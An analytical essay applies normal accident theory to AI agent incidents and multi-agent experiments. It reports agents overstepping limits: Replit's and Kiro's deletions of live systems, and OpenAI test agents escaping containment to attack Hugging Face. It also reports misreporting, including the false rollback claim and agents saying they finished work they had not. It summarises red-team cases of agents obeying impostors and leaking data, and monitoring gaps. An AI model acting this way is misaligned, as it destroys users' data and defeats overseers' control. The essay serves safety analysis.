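The outage began at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the fault to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2.25 a.m., but the outage lasted until 2.20 p.m. About four fifths of it came after they had repaired the original fault.

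The rest of the disruption came from the recovery. A program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them while DynamoDB was down. When the database returned, the program tried to re-register them all, but there were so many that its attempts expired before it could finish, and it started again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several fixes before limiting the incoming work and restarting machines at 4.14 a.m. New virtual servers then started before their network connections were ready, so automatic health checks sometimes treated working machines as broken and took them out of service. Engineers turned off part of this automatic response at 9.36 a.m.

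Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received over 11 million reports of problems at more than 2,500 companies, according to Salina Post (2025). CBS News puts the reports from American users at 3 million, though neither figure is a count of people.

AWS did have some slack, since virtual servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. Its customer support site also moved to another region as planned. But a part that handled account details began returning invalid answers, which locked customers out of the site. AWS had designed the site to bypass that part if it failed to answer, but not if it answered wrongly. Backups in tightly coupled systems often work only for the kinds of failure their designers planned for.

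This is the clearest system accident among these cases. AWS calls the collision between the two copies "an unlikely interaction", and it was possible only because the company ran several copies for safety. Its account mentions no AI. Programmers know that two processes can collide in this way, but probably no one could have predicted that this collision would lead to health checks removing working machines nearly six hours later.

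### The Replit agent

Replit sells a coding tool in which an AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, spent twelve days testing it. According to Tom's Hardware, which drew on his posts, he found on the ninth day that the agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. Huang (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that 1,206 records of executives were lost and that the agent also made up 4,000 user records.

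The agent also reported that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes rollbacks as covering database changes. The agent's wrong answer resembles the misleading indicator light at Three Mile Island, and it could have led a user to lose the data permanently.

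Replit and Lemkin agree on nearly all of what happened. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and wrote that this "should never be possible", in a post reproduced by NDTV. He offered a refund and promised an investigation. The evidence about why it happened is much weaker, because part of it comes from explanations that the agent wrote when Lemkin asked for them, and the agent had been wrong about the rollback.

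The company's first fix was to separate the development and live databases automatically. This suggests that Lemkin's written instructions had been the main barrier between the agent and the live data. The accident was foreseeable and involved little interaction apart from the agent's bad advice. The deletion left no time to respond, but the rollback provided slack afterwards.

Huang argues instead that people approve an agent's individual operations while the harm comes from the sequence, so a record could list 47 approvals without showing their combined effect. This could matter a great deal in long tasks made up of small changes. But it doesn't fit the Replit case well, because requiring confirmation before any deletion from a live database would probably have been enough to prevent the harm.

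His better example is the Meta safety researcher whose agent deleted her emails. She had asked it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but its memory system dropped that instruction. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it kept deleting emails until she shut down the process by hand. Her instruction and her stop commands both had to pass through the agent, so they were not independent safeguards.

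### Two disputes at Amazon

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had contributed to a 13-hour outage the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises both the report, which relied on four unnamed people, and the company's reply. Amazon also published a rebuttal.

The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) reports that the longest kept customers from checkout, prices and account details for six hours. An internal briefing note for a meeting about the outages mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon responded in a second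 post.

| Point in dispute | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December outage | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer had broader permissions than expected, and any tool could have done the same |
| Extent | 13 hours, in a system that customers use | One cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
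| A second AWS outage | Another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, was involved | The claim that a second event affected AWS is false |
| Cause of the March incidents | AI-assisted changes were one factor in a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025 | One incident involved AI, when an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool drew from an outdated internal wiki |
| New rules after March | Extra reviews of changes to critical systems | No new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |

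Both accounts of the December outage say that weak access controls let an engineer using an AI tool cause it, though only the press reports say that the tool deleted anything. The *Financial Times* adds that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that Amazon normally required. Amazon made such reviews mandatory afterwards. Whether the outage counts as an AI failure or a user error matters more for assigning blame than for predicting future outages.

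Amazon's claim that any tool could have done the same is true but incomplete. Permissions set too broadly by mistake do little harm until somebody uses them, but an agent that chooses its own method can use them in a way that causes an outage. An engineer repairing a small fault would probably not have started by deleting the environment, as Kiro reportedly did. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The December outage was small because it affected only one minor service. A deletion in DynamoDB might have caused an outage like the one in October.

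The March accounts may also both be right, since Amazon was describing one week and the briefing note a trend over several months. According to Roytburg, someone removed the reference to AI from the note before the meeting, which could have been done to correct an error or to hide an embarrassment. The accounts of the new rules are compatible too. NDTV cites a Business Insider report that Amazon required two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems for 90 days, and such a rule could apply whether or not AI had helped with a change.

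In the one March incident that Amazon connects to AI, an engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. AI affected complexity more than coupling, because the tool changed nothing itself and the engineer relied on its reading of an old page instead of on current information. Amazon also writes that its systems let the error "have broader impact than it should have". That is an admission of tight coupling, which would be a problem whatever the source of the error.

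The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* repeats reported estimates that an outage on 2 March caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure, promised "controlled friction" in changes to its most important parts, which would add what Perrow calls slack.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

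In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that people should expect and even welcome such incidents as technology grows more complicated. The essay compares the attack to the 1988 Morris worm. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, wrote a program that copied itself from computer to computer, apparently to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and within hours it had disabled about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network. The worm led to the founding of the first computer emergency response team.

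The worm only partly fits normal accident theory. It spread because the network was tightly coupled, but one faulty program caused the damage, which makes it closer to a component failure accident. The essay's lesson is also hard to reconcile with its title. Downer argues that normal accidents teach engineers little, so if the attack on Hugging Face taught the industry a great deal, that would be a reason to doubt that it was a normal accident.

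The greater difficulty in applying normal accident theory is that the agents were pursuing a goal. The essay quotes a message in which one agent wrote that it was stuck and suggested looking for the answer online. In the theory, parts break, or work as intended and combine badly, but they do not look for ways around the barriers. A part that does so changes the risk calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has four barriers, and each has a 1% chance of letting a random fault through. A fault would pass all four about once in 100 million times. But if an agent can make 300 independent attempts at each barrier and nobody intervenes, it has a 95% chance of passing any one of them and about an 82% chance of passing all four.

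Perrow's theory can still help to explain how far the agents got. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive quoted in the essay, described agents that had operated "undetected for weeks". If so, there was time to stop them, and the failure was in detecting them. The theory does not explain why the agents attacked, which researchers study by testing agents under controlled conditions. The attack is better described as a fault in the agents' aims that weak containment made worse.

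### Scores for the six cases

| Case | Did several failures interact? | Could anyone have foreseen it? | Was there time to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Yes, though most shared one wrong assumption | In kind, but not in detail | No |
| AWS, October 2025 | Yes | Hardly | Not at first, but partly in the later stages |
| Replit, July 2025 | Barely | Yes | No, but a rollback reversed it |
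| Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025 | Barely | Yes | Beforehand, if a second person had checked the change |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | In the incident that involved AI | Partly | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unclear | In kind, since agents had escaped from tests before | Apparently, if anyone had noticed |

The AWS outage is the clearest system accident among these cases, and it apparently did not involve AI. The Replit and Kiro cases are mostly short sequences in which too much access led to a loss, and ordinary precautions would have prevented them. Agents with wider access could still cause accidents like the AWS outage, but the Replit and Kiro cases are not examples of this.

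Hindsight affects the middle column most. The AWS employee called the outages foreseeable only after they had happened, and the colleague who granted the permissions presumably did not expect them.

### The same conditions without an accident

All six cases leave out similar systems that had no accident, a weakness Perrow saw in accident investigations. CrowdStrike's record is a partial exception because the mismatch existed for 142 days before the crash, and four earlier files of the same kind went out without trouble. Those files also skipped the staged release, so skipping it explains why the crash was so large but not why it came on 19 July.

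No such comparison is available for the AI cases. Suppose 20 companies have had an agent delete live data, and 18 of them had let the agent reach that data without a second approval. Whether this is evidence against such access depends on how common it is among all companies that use agents, which the case reports don't record. If 900 of every 1,000 allow it, 18 out of 20 is the expected result if the access had no effect on risk. If only 300 of every 1,000 allow it, and the 20 accidents happened among 1,000 companies, then 6% of the companies that allowed it had an accident, compared with about 0.3% of the rest.

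The same problem affects the argument about Amazon's tools. Huang writes that Amazon wanted its engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. If they met that target, roughly 80% of changes would have involved AI, and so would roughly 80% of the outages that changes caused, even if AI had no effect on safety. Amazon has said that AI's involvement in the outages was a coincidence and that it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how many changes engineers made with and without AI.

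Suppose 8,000 changes were made with AI in a month and caused three outages, while 2,000 were made without it and caused one. The headline would be that AI was involved in three out of four outages, but the outage rate per change would be lower with AI, at 0.0375% compared with 0.05%. Four outages are also too few to show that either way of working is safer.

Publicity also biases which incidents get recorded. The AI Incident Database now lists the Kiro outage, but Amazon says no customer ever asked about it, and the public learned of it about two months afterward because employees talked to a newspaper.

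## Experiments with interacting AI agents

Case reports leave out systems in which nothing went wrong, but experiments can include them. Researchers can run the same task many times with a fixed number of AI agents and change which of them exchange messages, or keep the pattern of messages and add agents. By contrast, a company that adds ten agents usually also links them to more of its software, so nobody can tell afterwards which change made an accident more likely.

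### The same team, connected in different ways

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks: web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, repairing software and running commands on a computer. This gave 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Each team had three agents doing the work, and two kinds of team also had a coordinator. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so no team could do better just by processing more text.

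| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Tasks completed | Coordination failures | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | None possible | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nobody; a program joins the answers unchecked | 37.0% | 0% | 17.2 |
| Centralised | Each agent with the coordinator | 46.3% | 1.8% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 47.7% | 3.2% | 7.8 |
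| Hybrid | Each agent with the coordinator and some with one another | 45.2% | 12.4% | 5.1 |

Coordination failures happen when agents misread a message, clash over who does what or lose track of the state of their shared work. They come closest to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity, since they arise only between parts. Teams with a coordinator had them 1.8% of the time, and letting the workers also talk to one another raised this to 12.4%. The number of workers was the same, so the extra connections probably explain the difference.

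Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated the amplification figures in the last column from transcripts, as the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figure of 17.2 for independent teams therefore does not mean that they failed 17 times as often as single agents. It is also unclear why teams that never coordinate score highest on this measure. Measured by unfinished tasks, the researchers report, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents. The success rates in the table show an even smaller gap, except for independent teams, which failed on 63.0% of tasks compared with 53.4% for single agents.

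The independent teams' poor results count against the view that every connection adds danger. Their agents could not pass mistakes to one another, but they could not catch one another's mistakes either. Messages between agents carry corrections as well as errors. A simple count of connections does not distinguish a link to a checker from a link to another system that an agent could damage.

The task mattered more than how the agents were organised. In financial analysis, centralised teams completed 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%, because one agent could read the news while others studied company filings and operations. In Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, centralised teams completed 28.2% of tasks and single agents 56.8%. Perrow lists a fixed order of steps as a feature of tight coupling, but the teams did worse because they spent their tokens on messages, so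 this result doesn't show that failures spread faster in such tasks.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted an equation to all 260 results and tested it on held-back results. Using the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, it accounted for 36.0% of the variation in success. Adding measures of how the teams coordinated raised this to 36.3%, and the full equation reached 37.3%. The number of agents had no significant effect by itself, though it ranged only from one to four. How the agents were connected therefore explained which kinds of error occurred, but neither the connections nor the number of agents explained much of the average success rate. An average can hide opposite effects, like those in finance and Minecraft. The equation still picked the best arrangement in 87% of the held-back cases, compared with 20% for a random choice.

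The equation did less well with newer models. On the web research tasks, it predicted that hybrid teams would be best with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but they were not best with any of the three. Independent teams again did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 (35% of tasks compared with 45%), but slightly better with the two Gemini models. The set had only 100 tasks, so the Gemini gaps of two and four percentage points could be due to chance. Still, the rule that unchecked teams do worse needs more support before anyone applies it to current models.

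### Adding agents

In a smaller experiment, Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine with two Gemini models. The weaker model did best with seven agents and worse with more. Decentralised teams using the stronger model did best with fewer. Larger teams also communicated far more. According to the researchers' fitted curve, going from three agents to six nearly triples the number of turns a task takes. This is less than the fivefold increase in the number of pairs of agents, but it leaves each agent less of a fixed budget for reasoning.

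*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in web development. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. The study didn't measure failures, so it provides little evidence about accidents, and the closeness of its figure to the earlier figure of seven may be a coincidence.

The experiments tested whether larger teams of agents are more likely to fail than small ones, and up to a point they were less likely to. These results do not refute the count-based forecast, because the number of agents working on one task is not the number of deployments. A company could, for example, run a thousand separate three-agent teams.

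### Teams with a faulty member

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) came closer to Perrow's question of how far a failure spreads. They put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, without warning the other agents. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made errors that were hard to notice, and in others they inserted errors directly into its messages.

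The systems had three structures. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents discuss the work as equals. In a hierarchy, one agent decides between answers from several others. With a faulty member, scores out of 100 fell by an average of 23.7 points in chains, 10.5 in flat teams and 5.5 in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Chains lost the most and hierarchies the least with both models and both methods.

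How the agents were connected seems to have mattered more than how many there were. The chains had three and five agents and the hierarchies three and four, so the teams differed little in size. One flat team had only two agents, so a single faulty agent made up half the team, yet flat teams still lost less performance on average than chains.

Two other differences between the systems may exaggerate the gap. One chain and one flat team did only programming, where a faulty agent lowered performance by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 in translation. In the hierarchies, several agents also attempted the same task, so the agent at the top could compare their answers. Part of the hierarchies' advantage came from this duplicated work, which is a form of slack.

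On Perrow's chart, a chain of agents belongs with dams. Its interactions are linear because it is easy to see which agent a mistake will reach next, but its coupling is tight because later agents have no other version of the work to use instead. If the result holds more widely, a simple arrangement of agents can be fragile without any interactive complexity.

In the two systems where Huang and colleagues compared positions, scores were also four or five points lower when the faulty agent assigned the work than when it did the work. An agent whose instructions all the others follow is a common-mode connection. The main runs never made the top agent of a hierarchy faulty, so the 5.5-point loss was measured with a sound supervisor and a faulty subordinate. The loss could be much larger with a faulty supervisor.

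The researchers then combined two remedies, telling every agent to challenge the work it received and adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In one chain of three agents, a faulty member had cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The remedies raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. Perrow warned that safety measures add parts and interactions, but in this test their benefits far outweighed any harm. Some inserted errors improved the results. In one example, an obvious mistake led a second agent to ask for a correction, and the first agent then fixed an older mistake as well.

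### Models that make the same mistakes

A checker can catch a mistake only if it does not make the same mistake itself. The beta-factor calculation for AI checkers assumed, for illustration, that 5% of each checker's failures were common to all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, which is closely related to this shared fraction.

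In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Using models from different companies helped only a little. In the first set, two models from the same company agreed about two percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A study by Goel and colleagues from about the same time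 also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

The effect on a checker depends on how it works. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and approves another model's answer if the two match. If the checker is wrong on 20% of the questions that the other model got wrong, it approves 12% of the wrong answers when matching errors are as common as in the first set, and about 7% when errors are random. The 60% figure therefore cannot replace the assumed 5%, because the share of common failures also depends on how often both models fail on the same question. That may happen much more often than in this example, since questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others.

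Kim, Garg and colleagues saw the same problem when they used models to grade other models. The graders overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves.

In another experiment, 20 simulated firms used models to choose job applicants. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm picked its model at random, about 20% got none. Some overlap in rejections is reasonable, because an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere. But the result shows that firms with different models can still behave almost like a single firm, which is what financial regulators fear in a falling market.

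Some test questions probably have wrong official answers, which weakens the evidence on shared errors because two models that agree on the true answer would count as sharing an error. This would affect the most accurate models most, because a smaller share of their apparent errors are real. It could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, but probably not why the average rate of agreement was nearly twice the rate expected by chance in one set and more than three times in the other.

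### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave up laboratory control for more realistic conditions. They ran six agents on separate virtual machines and gave them email accounts, persistent memory, a shared chat service and a command line that could run almost any program. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

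The paper describes eleven cases in detail. One is a success, in which an agent taught another how to download research papers. The other ten are failures, one of which happened after the two weeks.

| Outcome | Agents it needed |
|---|---|
| An agent disabled its own email program to protect an outsider's secret, which stayed in the mailbox anyway | One |
| Agents obeyed people other than their owners, and one gave away 124 email records | One |
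| An agent disclosed its owner's bank and medical details | One |
| An outsider's files filled a mail server until it stopped working | One |
| A model supplier's system cut off answers on politically sensitive topics | One |
| An agent under emotional pressure deleted records and agreed to leave the chat server | One |
| An agent accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted its own files | One |
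| Two agents kept a pointless conversation going for at least nine days | Two |
| An agent followed an outsider's harmful rules, tried to shut down other agents and passed the rules on | One to start, more to spread |
| An agent emailed a false accusation about a person to its whole contact list | One to start, more to spread |

Seven of the ten failures needed only one agent. A forecast based on the number of agents should work fairly well for these, because each extra agent with the same access and weaknesses adds a similar chance of failure. The harm still depended on what the agent could access. An agent without access to the mailbox could have been fooled just as easily but would have had no emails to disclose.

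The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, so it cost very little. It was not tightly coupled, since the owner had more than a week to stop it. An earlier incident shows how hard such a situation is to interpret. An owner saw two agents in what looked like an endless exchange, panicked and took one of them down, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

The episode closest to a system accident occurred in the conversation tests. One agent received its own chat messages back, took them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began to publish its source code so that the two could compare. Another agent described the confusion correctly but did nothing to end it. The first agent sorted it out after about six minutes. No component had failed, and probably nobody had expected a message label and a shared chat channel to interact this way.

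Connections between the agents also prevented harm. When a researcher made similar requests to two agents, one refused and warned the other, which then became more cautious. In a different test, the same two agents correctly rejected an impostor, but their reasoning was poor. They asked the owner to confirm his identity through the account that the impostor claimed was stolen, then treated each other's agreement as further proof. Both agents ran on the same model, so their agreement added little evidence.

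Several agents also reported finishing jobs they had not finished. For example, the agent that disabled its email program said the secret was gone. Such reports, like the Replit agent's wrong answer about the rollback, are examples of what Perrow called indirect information.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, which requires only one example, and did not try to estimate how often they do. The participants were looking for weaknesses, people started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The researchers also report five attempts that failed, including one to use an agent to spread a harmful message to others, and say that they did not record every failed attempt. The ten cases therefore can't show whether agents with more connections fail more often.

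### From short tasks to hazardous systems

None of these experiments involved a refinery, a hospital or a market, and most measured how often agents failed to finish a task or got it wrong. An agent that gives up and one that confidently opens the wrong valve would both score zero, though only the second is dangerous. The scores therefore don't show the difference that matters most for forecasting catastrophes.

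These studies are also better evidence about connection than about coupling. The researchers varied which agents talked to each other, but not how long a mistake took to have an effect or whether someone could undo it. Sammarco's study of office lights didn't vary those two things either. Only the chains in the study by Huang and colleagues bear on coupling, because they lacked alternatives, but they involved no time pressure.

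Another limit is that developers have since replaced the models in these experiments with more capable ones. This probably affects the numbers more than the general findings, such as the value of an independent check. Newer models could even strengthen the most robust result from Kim, Gu and colleagues, that teams gained little once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. If better models also share more of their remaining mistakes, a team of them may fail rarely, but its members will tend to fail together, so checks by similar models would add less protection as the models improve.

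The tasks were also short. Single agents in the main experiment had at most ten rounds of work per task, whereas an agent helping to run a plant might act thousands of times, with small errors building up between inspections. A better test would connect agents to a plant simulator and count simulated releases. Researchers could keep the number of agents and their model the same while varying the links between the agents and the minutes between a wrong setting and a release. If shortening that time increased releases much more than adding agents did in a separate run, the result would be direct evidence for the structure-based forecast. No experiment described here provides such evidence.

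## Assessing and loosening a planned deployment

A company that plans to use AI next year can't wait for an experiment that settles how much coupling matters, but it can turn Perrow's attributes into questions and answer them for its own system. The two deployments scored here are invented, and the scores are only illustrations.

One planned deployment is a note-taking assistant in 3,000 clinics. It listens to each consultation and drafts a note, which the doctor reads, corrects and signs. The other is an optimiser for a single hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels using hydrogen at high pressure. Every minute the optimiser changes temperatures and flows to get more fuel from the same oil. The reaction gives off heat, and the hotter it gets, the faster it runs. A separate system can shut the unit down in an emergency.

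### Scoring the two deployments

A deployment scores 0 on a question if it fits Perrow's description of a linear or loosely coupled system, 2 if it fits his description of a complex or tightly coupled system, and 1 if it falls in between. A range means that two careful assessors could disagree about the score.

| Complexity | Note-taking assistant | Refinery optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Could a fault in one part damage an unrelated part nearby? | 0: a bad note damages no equipment | 2: hot, pressurised equipment stands close together |
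| Do several parts depend on one? | 0–2: each clinic works alone, but all use one model | 1–2: the optimiser and the operators share sensors, though the shutdown system has its own |
| Do subsystems feed one another outside the main sequence? | 1: referrals and bills draw on the notes | 2: hot product leaving the reactor warms the oil going in |
| Are staff or materials hard to replace? | 0: any doctor can write a note | 1: only trained operators can run the unit |
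| Can an effect feed back into its cause? | 0–1: the assistant may reread its own old notes | 2: heat speeds up the reaction, which makes more heat |
| Does one control affect several things? | 0: a signature files one note | 2: the hydrogen flow affects both cooling and pressure |
| Do people have to infer what is happening? | 0–1: the doctor checks the draft from memory | 1–2: a few thermometers stand for a whole bed of catalyst |
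| Is part of the process poorly understood? | 1–2: nobody can say why the model left out a symptom | 1–2: nobody can say why the model chose a setting |
| Total out of 16 | 2–7 | 12–15 |

| Coupling | Note-taking assistant | Refinery optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Must the work go on without a pause? | 0: the doctor can write the note that evening | 2: the reaction runs at its own pace |
| Is the order of steps fixed? | 0: the doctor can see the next patient first | 2: each stage needs the output of the one before |
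| Is there only one method? | 0: the doctor can type | 0–2: ordinary controllers can replace the optimiser, but nothing replaces the reactor |
| Is there little spare time, stock or staff? | 0–1: it depends on whether clinics have booked more patients | 1: tanks hold some oil, but the shift has a fixed size |
| Do buffers exist only by design? | 0: paper will do | 2: the unit has only the relief valves its engineers installed |
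| Do substitutes exist only by design? | 0: a colleague can take notes | 1–2: operators can reroute a few flows by hand |
| Total out of 12 | 0–1 | 8–11 |

The two widest ranges come from uncertainty about where the system ends. An assessor who looks at one clinic finds no shared part, while one who looks at all 3,000 finds that they depend on the same model. Hopkins's complaint that Perrow's terms are vague is justified here, and more information about the clinics would not settle where the system ends. Other ranges would shrink with a little research. For example, an assessor can ask the supplier whether the assistant rereads old notes.

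The disagreements don't change the ranking of this pair, because the refinery's lowest totals are above the clinics' highest, as expected for two deployments chosen from opposite corners of Perrow's chart. The assistant's complexity total can vary by five points, so the method could not reliably rank two deployments only three points apart. The totals also weight every question equally, which nothing in Perrow's work justifies. Whether a process can wait may matter more than all the other coupling questions together.

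Researchers could measure agreement between assessors by having two people score the same deployments separately. Suppose they gave the same score 70% of the time. Two people choosing at random among three scores would agree a third of the time, so the assessors' agreement beyond chance would be (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 55% of the maximum possible. That would be enough to distinguish a refinery from a clinic, but probably not enough for a legal threshold.

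Neither total includes catastrophic potential or the amount of use. If each clinic writes 100 notes a day, the assistant drafts 300,000 a day. If one note in 100,000 contains an error that the doctor misses and that injures a patient, that is three injuries a day, or about 1,100 a year. The refinery might run for decades without hurting anyone and then kill a dozen people in an afternoon. A health ministry that wanted to reduce total injuries could reasonably start with the assistant, despite its low score. The score is more useful for finding deployments where one failure could become a disaster.

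### Starting from losses

A score gives little idea of what would go wrong. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the accident that people want to prevent. In her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken.

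One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers were told that, if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its settings unchanged. One day, just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As its designers had asked, it kept the water at its current low flow, and the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

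STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for applying STAMP before an accident. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or system states, that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. For every command, they ask how giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time could create a hazard. They then look for what might cause this and write requirements to prevent it.

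For the optimiser, one loss is the death of a worker and one hazard is a reactor above its safe temperature. An unsafe control action would be to raise the incoming oil's temperature while the flow of cooling hydrogen is falling. This could happen because a sensor is stuck, or because the optimiser learned from years of data in which the hydrogen flow never fell. The requirement might be that a simple program, separate from the optimiser, blocks any temperature increase when the hydrogen flow is below a set level. An engineer can build that program, but could not work out what to build from a total of 13 out of 16.

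STPA also finds hazards in the deployment with the low score. In the clinics, one unsafe control action is a doctor signing a draft that leaves out a drug allergy. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to AI that helps doctors diagnose disease. The hazards it identifies include doctors relying on the system too much and distrusting it unreasonably. A designer has to watch for both, because a warning on every result might fix the first problem and cause the second. The analysis leaves out faults in the data and the algorithm, so it covers only part of the risk.

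STPA is harder to apply when the controller is a neural network. Engineers can usually examine the separate parts of a conventional controller, but a learned one goes straight from sensor readings to actions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the task instead of the controller. The team trained a simulated delivery drone on its whole mission, then planned separate tests for navigation, avoiding obstacles and landing. Their method adds disturbances such as sensor noise, delayed responses and winds of up to 40 miles an hour, and uses the failures to improve training. A refinery could test its optimiser separately during start-up, steady running and shutdown. Senczyszyn and colleagues say their method cannot give formal guarantees, and a test can only include disturbances that somebody has thought of.

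*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI laboratory, reconstructed from public documents. One of its unsafe control actions is an order to shut down the agent that comes after the agent has already done harm. According to the paper, this could happen without any broken part if the laboratory's approval procedure takes too long or the warning waits in a queue. The paper also questions a 30-minute delay in monitoring, during which an agent acting once a second would take 1,800 actions. The analysis arrives at tight coupling without using Perrow's list because STPA involves working out when each command has to arrive.

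The paper's analysts accept that other people working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They argue correctly that STPA opens such judgments to inspection, but it doesn't make the judgments agree. They also decline to rank their hazards, because they lack data on frequency and severity. An insurer therefore cannot use STPA to decide which of a thousand deployments to visit first. A rough score could sort the deployments, so that analysts could spend their time on the few at the top.

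### Remedies and their costs

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow divided risky technologies into those society should abandon, such as nuclear power, those it should restrict, and those it should keep but improve, such as chemical plants. Bianchi and colleagues mention only abandonment and redesign, and they rule out abandoning AI. They may be right about AI as a whole, but a refinery can easily give up one optimiser. Restriction, which they leave out, is probably the most useful option for AI, since a company can keep a model but remove its ability to change anything.

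Leveson and her colleagues prefer to remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. Dulac and colleagues say that the most cost-effective ways to improve safety often make a system less complex. They concede that designers build tightly coupled systems because these are often more capable and efficient. Each way of loosening the two deployments likewise makes them less capable or less efficient.

| Remedy | Refinery optimiser | Note-taking assistant | Cost |
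|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Ordinary controllers run the unit | Doctors write their own notes | The whole benefit |
| Scale back | The optimiser only recommends settings | The assistant covers only routine visits | Staff time and some of the benefit |
| Remove the hazard | The controllers cannot accept a setting near the danger zone | The assistant has no access to prescriptions | Less fuel from each barrel; doctors enter prescriptions themselves |
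| Confirmation screen | An operator approves each change | The doctor already signs each note | Attention |
| Rate limit | The temperature setting moves at most one degree in ten minutes | The supplier caps how many notes the system files per minute | Slower response |
| Staged release | The optimiser starts with one setting | An update goes to 30 clinics first | Everyone else waits for improvements |
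| Manual fallback | Crews practise running the unit without it | Doctors write some notes by hand | Training time and lower output |

The confirmation screen that Bianchi and colleagues proposed for cars works best when there are few decisions. If the optimiser proposes a change every minute and an operator needs 20 seconds to check each one, checking takes a third of the operator's time. Few people would stay careful through 480 approvals in an eight-hour shift. The refinery could group the changes and ask for approval once an hour, but it would then lose much of the gain from adjusting the unit every minute.

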